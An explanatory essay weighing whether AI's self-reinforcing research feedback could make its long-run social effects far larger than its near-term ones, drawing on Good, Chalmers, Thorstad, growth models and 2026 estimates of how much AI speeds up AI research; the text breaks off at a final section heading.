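# Could AI's self-reinforcing growth make its long-run effects on society far larger than its near-term ones?

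## What the claim says and how to measure it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems able to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing software, proving theorems or reading X-rays. Developers train most current systems by running a learning program over very large amounts of data. Compute is the usual word for the computing power that goes into training the systems, running them and testing research ideas. AI differs from most earlier inventions in that it can help with inventing, and in particular with inventing better AI. (A good lathe helps to make more lathes, but it does not design the next one.)

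AI that improves AI forms a feedback loop, in which what a system produces today becomes an input to what it produces tomorrow. Some writers argue that if this loop keeps running, AI's effects on society over the next decade or two will be small compared with its effects over the following centuries. The mathematician I. J. Good published the first step of this argument in 1965, but the conclusion requires much more.

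### Five statements in one

The claim combines five statements, and any of them could be false while the others are true.

1. AI improves the process that makes AI. In the full form, recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.
2. That process can continue without ever more human researchers, money or chips from outside.
3. Its gains reach society. This takes diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life after its invention.
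4. The ceiling is far away. Growth curves often flatten as they near a limit (saturation), and this one would have to stay clear of its limit for a long time.
5. Nothing stops it first, such as a war that cuts off the supply of advanced chips or a collective decision not to build advanced AI.

Whether the statement about outside input holds depends on where one draws the boundary. Chips come from outside an AI laboratory, but they are made within the economy, which can make more of them once AI has enlarged it. Research that might stall with a fixed stock of chips could continue for decades in an economy that keeps adding to the stock.

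Someone who gave each statement an 80 percent chance, and treated them as independent, would give all five together only 33 percent. The statements are not independent, because fast progress could alarm a government into stopping it, and large profits could pay for more chips. The 33 percent therefore only illustrates how little the first statement establishes on its own. Believers differ in how certain they are of the whole claim. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, distinguish "strong transformationalists", who think a radical transformation is inevitable, from "weak" ones such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2009 thought it likely if current technological trends continued and superintelligence was feasible.

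### Self-enhancing does not mean accelerating

A process is self-enhancing if its results raise its ability to produce further results. It is self-perpetuating if it continues without ever-increasing outside input. A process can have both properties without its growth rate rising. For example, a savings account at a fixed 2 percent earns interest on its interest and needs no further deposits, but its growth rate stays at 2 percent. Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger property because it requires the growth rate of AI capability to keep rising while outside inputs, such as human labour and chips, stay fixed.

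A self-enhancing process can still level off. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) gives an example in which a first generation of AI researchers finds ways to double the performance of the next generation, which then achieves only a 1.5-fold improvement, and so on. If the gains keep halving, to 25 percent and then 12.5 percent, each generation improves its successor, but performance never exceeds about 4.8 times its starting level.

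The problem in that example is diminishing returns, meaning each further unit of effort yields less than the one before. Economists measure how strongly an output responds to an input with an elasticity, the percentage change in the output when that input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. If returns don't diminish too quickly, the loop can instead produce an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast, runaway growth in capability. In some growth models, capability reaches infinity in finite time.

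### The gap from a world without AI

AI's effects should be measured against a baseline, the course society would have taken without AI. Without that baseline, the claim is trivially true, because ordinary growth also produces much larger changes over long periods. An economy growing 2 percent a year is 22 percent larger after 10 years and about 52 times its original size after 200, so a comparison of 2026 with 2226 would show an enormous difference even if AI had no effect.

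Against a baseline, effects come in two kinds. A level effect is a one-time gain. A growth effect is a lasting change in the growth rate, so that the gap keeps widening. If the economy grows at rate *g* without AI and *g* + *d* with it, then after *t* years the economy with AI is larger by the factor

((1 + *g* + *d*) / (1 + *g*))^*t*

With *g* at 2 percent and *d* at half a percentage point, the factor is 1.05 after ten years. A one-time gain of 5 percent would give the same factor, so even a perfect measurement of the gap at that point could not distinguish the two. After two centuries, the gap from the one-time gain is still 5 percent, while the gap from faster growth is about 2.7-fold.

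| Effect of AI, on a baseline of 2 percent growth | Size relative to baseline after 10 years | After 50 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time gain of 5 percent | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Growth of 2.5 percent from now on | 1.05 | 1.28 | 2.7 |
| Growth of 20 percent for ten years, then 2 percent again | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, with three older inventions. The light bulb raised output per hour while workplaces were adopting it, but the extra growth stopped once everyone had light bulbs. The electric dynamo was a general-purpose technology, one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions, such as factories laid out around electric motors instead of belts. Each of these inventions temporarily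 raises growth, and a long series of them can keep growth up for decades. The microscope made research itself more productive, and the paper credits such "inventions of methods of invention" with a sustained rise in growth. Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI has characteristics of both the dynamo and the microscope, but that this doesn't settle how large the gain will be or how soon it will arrive.

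The best-known type of economic forecast treats AI more like the light bulb. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, multiplies the share of the US economy that AI will affect (about 10 percent, rising to 15) by the savings it brings there (about 25 percent of labour costs, rising to 40), and spreads the result over a timetable for adoption. The forecast puts output 1.5 percent higher in 2035 than it would be without AI, and 3.7 percent higher in 2075. Once adoption saturates, growth returns to trend, except for a lasting increase of just under 0.04 percentage points, which arises because the sectors that gain most from AI also grow fastest. Compounded for 200 years, that increase would raise output by about 8 percent. Arnon acknowledges leaving out any effect of AI on innovation, so the forecast omits the feedback loop and can't be evidence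 against a claim that depends on it. Its savings figure also comes from studies of tools from 2025 and earlier, which were much weaker than those of late 2026.

Nobody can observe the baseline, which is how fast the economy would grow without AI. US income per person has grown at close to 2 percent a year for 150 years, and the economist Charles Jones notes that neither electricity nor the computer changed the long-run rate. Timothy Taylor, who summarises Jones's article in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), suggests that the economy may have needed all those inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent. If so, growth might fall below 2 percent without AI, and AI could raise growth above that baseline even if the measured rate did not change.

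### A slow version and a fast version

In the slow version of the claim, AI adds a little to growth each year and these gains compound over centuries. The economist Tyler Cowen is close to this view. In Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023), he guessed that AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual US growth. At 2 percent annual growth, an income of about $80,000 per person becomes about $215,000 after 50 years. An extra half point raises that to about $275,000. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen kept the half-point estimate, still calling it a guess, and argued that compounding would make the world very different within a few decades. Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, also expects a large economic impact to take decades. So do Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, whose case Steve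 Newman examines in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*.

In the fast version, AI compresses centuries of change into years, so the near-term effects are also enormous. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who hold this view, think it more likely than not that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress within a decade, even after allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Their argument does not require self-sustaining acceleration, to which Forethought gives roughly even odds. In their conservative scenario, the feedback loop of AI improving its own software never becomes self-sustaining, but total AI research effort still grows fivefold a year because developers keep adding chips and raising algorithmic efficiency (which doubles when the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves).

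Ten years of economic growth at 20 percent a year would expand the economy about as much as 90 years at 2 percent. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, two debaters disagree about how likely growth like that is. One gives it a 65 percent chance once AI automates the vast majority of human tasks. The other, who also expects AI to raise growth, gives it 10 to 20 percent.

Some forecasts predict slow change at first and much faster change later. Jones and Christopher Tonetti, whose results Coey (2026) discusses in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, find output about 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. The delay comes from weak links, which are necessary tasks that improve slowly and so limit the output of everything that depends on them. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates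 only after automation has removed the vast majority of these weak links. Newman describes a similar pattern, with a looser argument, in Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*. He thinks people exaggerate what AI will do in the next few years, but would not be surprised if it became more adaptable than humans within decades, with drastic change soon after.

The fast version supports the headline claim less than one might expect. In the last row of the table, AI makes the economy five times larger than the baseline within ten years, and the gap never widens after that. An extra half point of growth would take about 330 years to produce the same gap. If the economy also has a ceiling that it would eventually reach without AI, the gap shrinks as the baseline catches up. So one can consistently expect very large effects from AI and deny that the long-run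 effects will be larger than the near-term ones.

### Amara's law

Newman introduces his case with a saying common in this debate, that people expect too much of a new technology in the short run and too little in the long run. This is known as Amara's law, after Roy Amara, an engineer who led the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation.

The attribution to Amara looks sound, but the date is uncertain. A colleague's obituary, Boing Boing's *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP* (2008), attributes the words to him. Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara from 1984, told the journalist Matt Ridley that the saying probably first appeared in a report from the 1960s or 1970s, and that Amara thought of it as an observation, not a law (Ridley, *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*). Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) gives the year as 1978 without naming a document.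 It also cites a similar saying from 1965, when J. C. R. Licklider was already calling it "a modern maxim" that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten. Bill Gates's 1996 version, recorded by the quotation site WIST (2023), compares two years with ten.

In Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), the economist Shane Greenstein gives decent reasons why the pattern is common. Early forecasters overlook dull obstacles such as procurement, training and licensing, and they also fail to see how thousands of separate adaptations will add up. MP3 compression worked well from the start, but the music business had no licences or payment models for it, and for years the main results were lawsuits and falling revenue. Two decades later, streaming had reorganised the whole trade. Greenstein concludes only that the long run may well be great and that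 nobody can forecast its details.

The saying is very weak evidence about AI. It describes forecasters' errors, and an effect that people underestimate can still be small. It also does not obviously apply when the forecast is already that AI will transform civilisation. Its time scale is too short as well, since Ridley estimates that expectations turn out about right after 15 years, and none of these versions was about centuries.

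Selection is another problem, since people mostly quote the saying about technologies that succeeded. A post on Andrew Gelman's blog (2018) lists big goals that proved far harder than people around 1970 had expected. In the comments, Mark Palko doubted that even computing had beaten expectations by much, since Moore's law, the forecast of steady exponential progress in chips, dates from 1965. In an older counterexample, the historian Henry Adams overestimated the long run. Fisher and Severini recount that in 1909 he extrapolated from coal extraction to predict that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

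### Changes that growth figures miss

Output is a convenient but incomplete measure. Nuclear weapons, for example, permanently changed relations between great powers, but their effect is hard to see in a chart of income per person. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, therefore start from practically irreversible change, which no motivated group could undo, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. They then distinguish three levels of such change by how broad and how extreme it is.

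- **Narrowly transformative AI** could bring practically irreversible change mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education. The historical analogue is the effect of nuclear weapons on war.
- **Transformative AI** could do so across most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A pervasive rise in productivity would be one sign of it.
- **Radically transformative AI** could, in addition, radically change the measures of human progress and well-being themselves, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

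The difference between electricity and the industrial revolution is roughly the difference between sustaining growth and changing its rate. On Jones's figures, electricity left the long-run growth rate unchanged, whereas Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone describe the industrial revolution as the beginning of self-sustaining, accelerating economic growth. They also find no clear case of a single technology producing radical change alone. Such changes seem to have come from clusters of technologies, although AI may itself count as a cluster.

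Their levels describe potential, not a timetable. AI might reach the radical level without visibly passing through the lower ones, or it might stop at a lower one. Whittlestone and Sam Clarke later surveyed possible long-term impacts, many of which do not depend on growth.

Irreversibility could also make AI's long-run effects large without a feedback loop, through lock-in, a state of society that is very hard to change once established. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone class AI surveillance as narrowly transformative, but concede that it could matter far more widely if it led to robust authoritarianism. A regime could use it to stay in power for centuries even if AI stopped improving after the first decade, and output might stay close to the baseline throughout.

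## How AI research can feed on its own results

The argument that machines could set off a runaway process of self-improvement is about sixty years old, and in its original form it takes three sentences. I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The rest goes like this:

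1. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
3. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

Given the definition, the second step is hard to dispute, but the third has two problems. A machine that could design a better one might never do so, for example because of a war or because nobody wants it to. And "better" could mean any amount of improvement, so the gains could shrink with each generation.

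### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument in stages, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which stage fails. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human ("AI+").
3. Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse ("AI++").

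"Soon after" means within decades, and the first premise allows centuries. All three premises hold only "absent defeaters", such as disasters, deliberate prevention or lack of interest.

For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers who do have foresight should manage it much faster. The second premise rests on the observation that developers can usually extend a method that works, for example by improving a learning algorithm or running it for longer. (Not every way of producing intelligence is like this. As Chalmers points out, better sex does not make for cleverer babies.)

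The third premise contains Good's argument, which Chalmers turns into a proof by induction. Suppose the first AI+ is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer. Suppose also that a 10 percent increase in a designer's intelligence always allows a 10 percent increase in the intelligence of what it can build. Then the first AI+ builds a second that is 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 generations, intelligence has grown more than a hundredfold, an increase Chalmers suggests as a possible threshold for AI++.

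The second "suppose" is the premise that Good left unstated. Chalmers calls it the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument and describes how it could fail. There may be an upper limit to intelligence. Intelligence may not correlate with skill at design. Or returns may diminish, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, where gains halve from one generation to the next.

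Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis only briefly, and his support is thin for a premise the argument depends on. He thinks a 10 percent gain in ability might well lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10 percent. His example is Alan Turing, whose design abilities exceeded an average person's by a relatively small amount, but who designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. He also notes that the thesis need only hold for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. Chalmers later replied to 26 contributions to a symposium on the article, and was mildly disappointed that none focused on the thesis.

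The argument also works without a general notion of intelligence, as long as there is some capacity, such as programming, that makes it easier to create systems with still more of that capacity. But people mostly care about other capacities, such as doing science or making peace, and those will grow only if they correlate with the self-amplifying one. Chalmers expects enough of them to correlate for the explosion to be interesting, but calls the extent of the correlation an open question.

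### A growth model with three outcomes

A model from the economics of innovation replaces "proportionate" with a number. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 and apply it to algorithmic efficiency, *A*. In its simplest form,

d*A*/d*t* = *L*^λ × *A*^*p*

Here *L* is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of new improvements with respect to effort, so if λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the new improvements. The exponent *p* is the elasticity of new improvements with respect to the efficiency already achieved. If *p* is negative, past discoveries have used up the easy ideas, so the next ones come more slowly, whereas if it is positive, past discoveries help with the next ones.

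Now fix the research effort, choose units so that its contribution equals 1, and start from *A* = 1. This leaves d*A*/d*t* = *A*^*p*. The growth rate is d*A*/d*t* divided by *A*, which is *A*^(*p* − 1), so it falls as *A* grows if *p* is below 1 and rises if *p* is above 1. The solution, for any *p* other than 1, is

*A* = (1 + (1 − *p*)*t*)^(1/(1 − *p*))

With *p* = 0.5, the solution is (1 + *t*/2)². With *p* = 1, it is the exponential e^*t*. With *p* = 1.5, it is 1/(1 − *t*/2)², which reaches infinity at *t* = 2.

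| Time | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | 22,000 | – |
| 100 | 2,601 | 3 × 10⁴³ | – |

The model reaches infinity because each doubling takes less time than the last. At *p* = 1.5, each takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into a finite time. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the result means that growth speeds up until something outside the model stops it.

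The first column is the most instructive about the long run. At *p* = 0.5 the growth rate keeps falling, from 100 percent per unit of time at the start to about 2 percent at *t* = 100, and the proportionality thesis is false throughout. Yet efficiency has grown 2,600-fold by then and has no upper limit. Chalmers's example of diminishing returns stalls because the gains halve with each generation, which is much faster than the decline here. Ruling out a vast long-run effect therefore requires showing that returns diminish fast enough, not just that they diminish and that there will be no explosion.

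One unit of time in the model is roughly one year at the recent pace of progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This is an average growth rate of about 94 percent a year, with continuous compounding. If research effort stopped growing now and *p* were 0.5, the next 700-fold gain would take about 51 years instead of seven. That is a large slowdown, but it would matter much less in a comparison of 2026 with 2226.

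The value 0.5 is only an illustration, and a lower *p* weakens the argument. At *p* = 0 efficiency grows 101-fold by *t* = 100, and at *p* = −1 only 14-fold. The model also sets no upper limit on efficiency, and a 2,600-fold gain in efficiency does not mean a 2,600-fold effect on society.

### When AI does the research

In the model so far, people do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues then add AI capability as an input to research alongside human labour. Capability depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute. This creates a second loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and the AI then helps find still better ones.

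To find the strength of this loop, follow a 1 percent rise in efficiency around it. Suppose that it raises capability by 0.8 percent, and that each percent of capability raises the output of research by half a percent. Then the rise comes back as 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 percent more research output. Elasticities along a loop multiply, and separate loops add up. The growth rate rises only if research output goes up by more than efficiency itself does, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

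*self-feedback* + (*effect of capability on research* × *effect of efficiency on capability*) > 1

The self-feedback is the earlier *p*. If it is 0.5 and the new loop adds 0.4, the total is 0.9 and growth still slows. If AI becomes more useful in research, so that the loop adds 0.6, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates, although neither loop would be strong enough alone. With constant elasticities, the total can replace *p* in the earlier solution. At 1.1, efficiency reaches infinity at *t* = 10. At 0.9, it grows about 26-billion-fold by *t* = 100, compared with 2,600-fold without AI's help. A number that large mostly shows that some ceiling would matter first. Still, a loop too weak to cause an explosion can greatly change the long run.

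The condition differs from Good's argument in two ways. First, Good assumed that once machines can design better machines, an explosion must follow. Cunningham and colleagues show that it need not, even if AI does all the research, because returns may diminish too quickly or some other input may run short. Second, the condition doesn't mention full automation, so a loop in which people still do part of the work can in principle meet it.

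It also avoids a problem that Chalmers raises about measuring intelligence. If the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. In the condition for algorithmic efficiency, the scale of capability cancels out. A scale that halves the effect of efficiency on measured capability also doubles the measured effect of capability on research, so the product stays the same.

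The elasticities may change, however, so acceleration today would not guarantee acceleration forever. Suppose that training requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one. Overall efficiency can then at most double, however good AI gets at that process. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will probably help more with some parts of AI development than with others, and most where results are easy to check.

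They also allow for a version of Chalmers's worry about correlation. The loop only requires AI to get better at finding algorithms, so if this narrow ability improves faster than the abilities that matter elsewhere in the economy, algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while economic output does not. Other versions of the model add loops through the economy, which can increase the total feedback. Their tentative calibration from September 2026 suggests that the research loop is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but has been getting stronger.

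### How fast research gets harder

In most fields where economists have looked, research gets harder as it goes on. The standard reference is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The philosopher David Thorstad relies on this case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the most thorough philosophical attack on the intelligence explosion. He reports the finding that the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The doublings continued because the industry kept putting in more labour and capital. Thorstad also cites other studies on drugs and agriculture. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one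 per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. In agriculture, rich countries increased research spending by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

These cases are good evidence that *p* is below 1, meaning that a fixed number of human researchers will not produce accelerating progress. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when the product of the research can do the research itself. For example, chip capacity doubled every two years for 43 years, which is about 21 or 22 doublings, or a factor of three million. Over the same period, the effort needed for each doubling rose 18-fold, which is only about four doublings. If doubling the effort doubles the output, these figures imply that *p* is about 0.8. But if every doubling in chip capacity had also doubled the research effort, effort would have grown far faster than the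 problem got harder, and progress would have accelerated. That didn't happen because a faster chip is not a researcher, but an AI system that does research is closer to being one.

The return to research, usually written *r*, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the model above, it equals λ/(1 − *p*). For chips, it is about 5 by the preceding calculation. If AI does all the research, and each doubling of software doubles the research effort, the condition for acceleration is *r* > 1.

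Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the threshold with a small example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only 50 percent more papers than the last, they take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over one month and so on, and progress becomes infinite after eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

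To estimate *r* for AI, Eth and Davidson draw on work by the research group Epoch AI. For image recognition, the central estimate is 1.4, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.8 and 2.4. Central estimates for neighbouring fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle. Eth and Davidson then use their judgement to adjust the estimate twice. They first raise it to between 1 and 4, because the data omit much of the gain from new capabilities and from improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more compute for experiments, whereas the scenario holds hardware fixed.

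The estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, and the adjustments are as large as the quantity in dispute. This evidence is enough to make a software-only explosion plausible, but not probable. It also weakens the view that diminishing returns rule one out, since all these estimates already include them.

Even growth that eventually fizzles out could be fast at first. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If *r* is 3, doubling times shorten from a month to 19 days, then 12, then under eight, until *r* falls. Eth and Davidson accept that *r* must fall eventually and would be zero at the physical limit of what fixed hardware can do.

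Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill are more doubtful about the numbers. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), they also get central estimates of *r* above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models when they count published papers as the research input. But language model researchers took important ideas from computer vision, and companies use ideas from universities, so counting one field's papers misses some of the effort behind its progress. Including the missing effort could raise *r* if that effort grew more slowly than the effort in the data. Ho and Whitfill's second method uses OpenAI's staff and spending on compute, and gives an *r* of about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1.

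Their correction for compute is larger. They estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of the research input, so extra AI researchers on fixed hardware would expand only the other third. In a standard model of how the two inputs combine, this cuts every estimate to a third of its value, which puts them all below 1. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments, and that able AI researchers would waste fewer of them. The evidence on how far labour can replace compute is inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried two specifications on data from four AI companies and got divergent results.

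Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the model applies at all to such an extreme case. Jones built it for economies whose inputs grow by a few percent a year, not by orders of magnitude, and it sets no limit on how much research can be done in parallel. With enough researchers, it predicts unlimited progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time to run and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Most such models also treat progress as more copies of the same AI rather than smarter AI, which could help research much more or much less than extra copies would. Ho and Whitfill recommend experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover.

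### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may come close to human levels of it. But he disputes the claim that AI's intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He thinks a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders haven't supplied any.

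His objections to the two best-known philosophical defences are persuasive. Chalmers's example of Turing comes from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it cannot show that high returns continue. It also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, and they didn't design computers. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* divides the effort put into improving AI by the difficulty of improving it. To get explosive growth, Bostrom supposes that the difficulty falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, which amounts to *p* = 2 in the growth model. He bases this on a scenario in which AI doubles in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he says would roughly match Moore's law combined with software advances. But Bloom and colleagues found that the effort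 behind Moore's law had to rise 18-fold.

Thorstad also warns against extending curves. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population growth and found that the population would become infinite in 2026. The United Nations now projects that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The warning applies fully to forecasts that extrapolate from past AI progress, but less to estimates of *r*, which describe the mechanism behind the curve. Those estimates still come from past data, though, and nobody knows how long *r* will keep its value.

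He argues that research has diminishing returns because ideas get harder to find no matter who looks for them, so replacing human researchers with AI will not help. Even a slow decline in research productivity does become very large when compounded over many rounds of self-improvement. But the number and quality of AI researchers compound over the same rounds, and he gives no reason to think that the decline compounds faster. The outcome still depends on whether *r* is above 1.

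Thorstad illustrates bottlenecks with an algorithm that has ten parts. If nine become much faster and the tenth does not, the whole can run at most ten times faster. Physical constraints work in a similar way, since mines, factories and power stations take years to build. Both are strong objections to an explosion that takes months. Over longer periods, their strength depends on whether the obstacle is permanent. A shortage that took 30 years to overcome would rule out anything like Bostrom's scenario, but would only delay the growth that matters when comparing effects over two centuries.

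The remaining argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance. Transistor counts grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. One difficulty with this argument is the choice of scale. Chess ratings are roughly logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in odds, and neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence. The feedback loop depends on how much more research the improved system gets done, which chess ratings don't measure.

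Thorstad's paper leaves the intelligence explosion without a good philosophical proof. Supporters still have to provide evidence for it, and estimates of *r* between 0.5 and 2 are not enough. The paper does not argue against slower kinds of growth. Thorstad distinguishes the intelligence explosion from "a variety of weaker economic claims", which he considers highly contentious but worth serious consideration.

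## What current measurements say about the feedback

The published estimates of *r* come from years when people did almost all the research. By 2026, AI was writing much of the code at the companies that develop it, and researchers could begin to look for the feedback directly. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### A threshold of 15 percent

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmark tests. With this measure, acceleration can sustain itself only if the product of three factors exceeds 1, which a company could check.

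- **The return to research, *r*.** Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown roughly threefold a year, so *r* is about 1.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points (6.5 points for each increase by a factor of *e*).
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more ECI point, and almost nobody has measured it.

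Given the first two factors, the third has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point, for each doubling of efficiency to take no longer than the last. With *r* at 1, each doubling needs twice the research effort of the previous one to take the same time. A doubling brings 4.5 points, and 4.5 gains of about 15 percent, continuously compounded, double the effort.

The latest Claude model in their calculation, Opus 4.8, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. When the older model came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped programmers up, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is ln(4)/16, or about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the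 same 16 points.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, which would put the true average below 9 percent. But they think the effect per point is rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. An average doesn't show this rise. If the entire fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have been worth 17 percent, which is above the threshold.

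The threshold is also less certain than it looks, because *r* = 1 depends on one estimate of algorithmic progress from 2024. The paper lists several others, and the table shows what each would imply if research effort still grew threefold a year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Implied *r* | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18 percent |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15 percent |
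| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13 percent |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7 percent |

On the highest estimate, 9 percent would already be enough. Faster growth in research effort would push the threshold back up, and effort has probably grown faster since companies began running large numbers of coding agents. The calibration is therefore weak evidence that the threshold has not yet been reached, and hardly any evidence for a particular date.

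### How much faster researchers work

The fourfold figure comes from a survey, and people are bad at answering this kind of question. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had examined an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found that it provided little evidence (METR, 2026). Its reasons were the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

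Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain as one that would leave Anthropic indifferent between keeping its AI and having technical staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without it. The post considers a gain of that size very unlikely. METR's survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, produced answers between 1.4 and 2.

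Counting lines of code avoids the problem of self-report but can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that lines of code per engineer per day had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the figure is still informative. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

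Over the same 16 ECI points, a twofold gain averages about 4 percent per point. An eightfold gain, which is the result if the code count is taken at face value, averages 13 percent. All of these figures are below 15 percent, but each is an average with the same weakness as before.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

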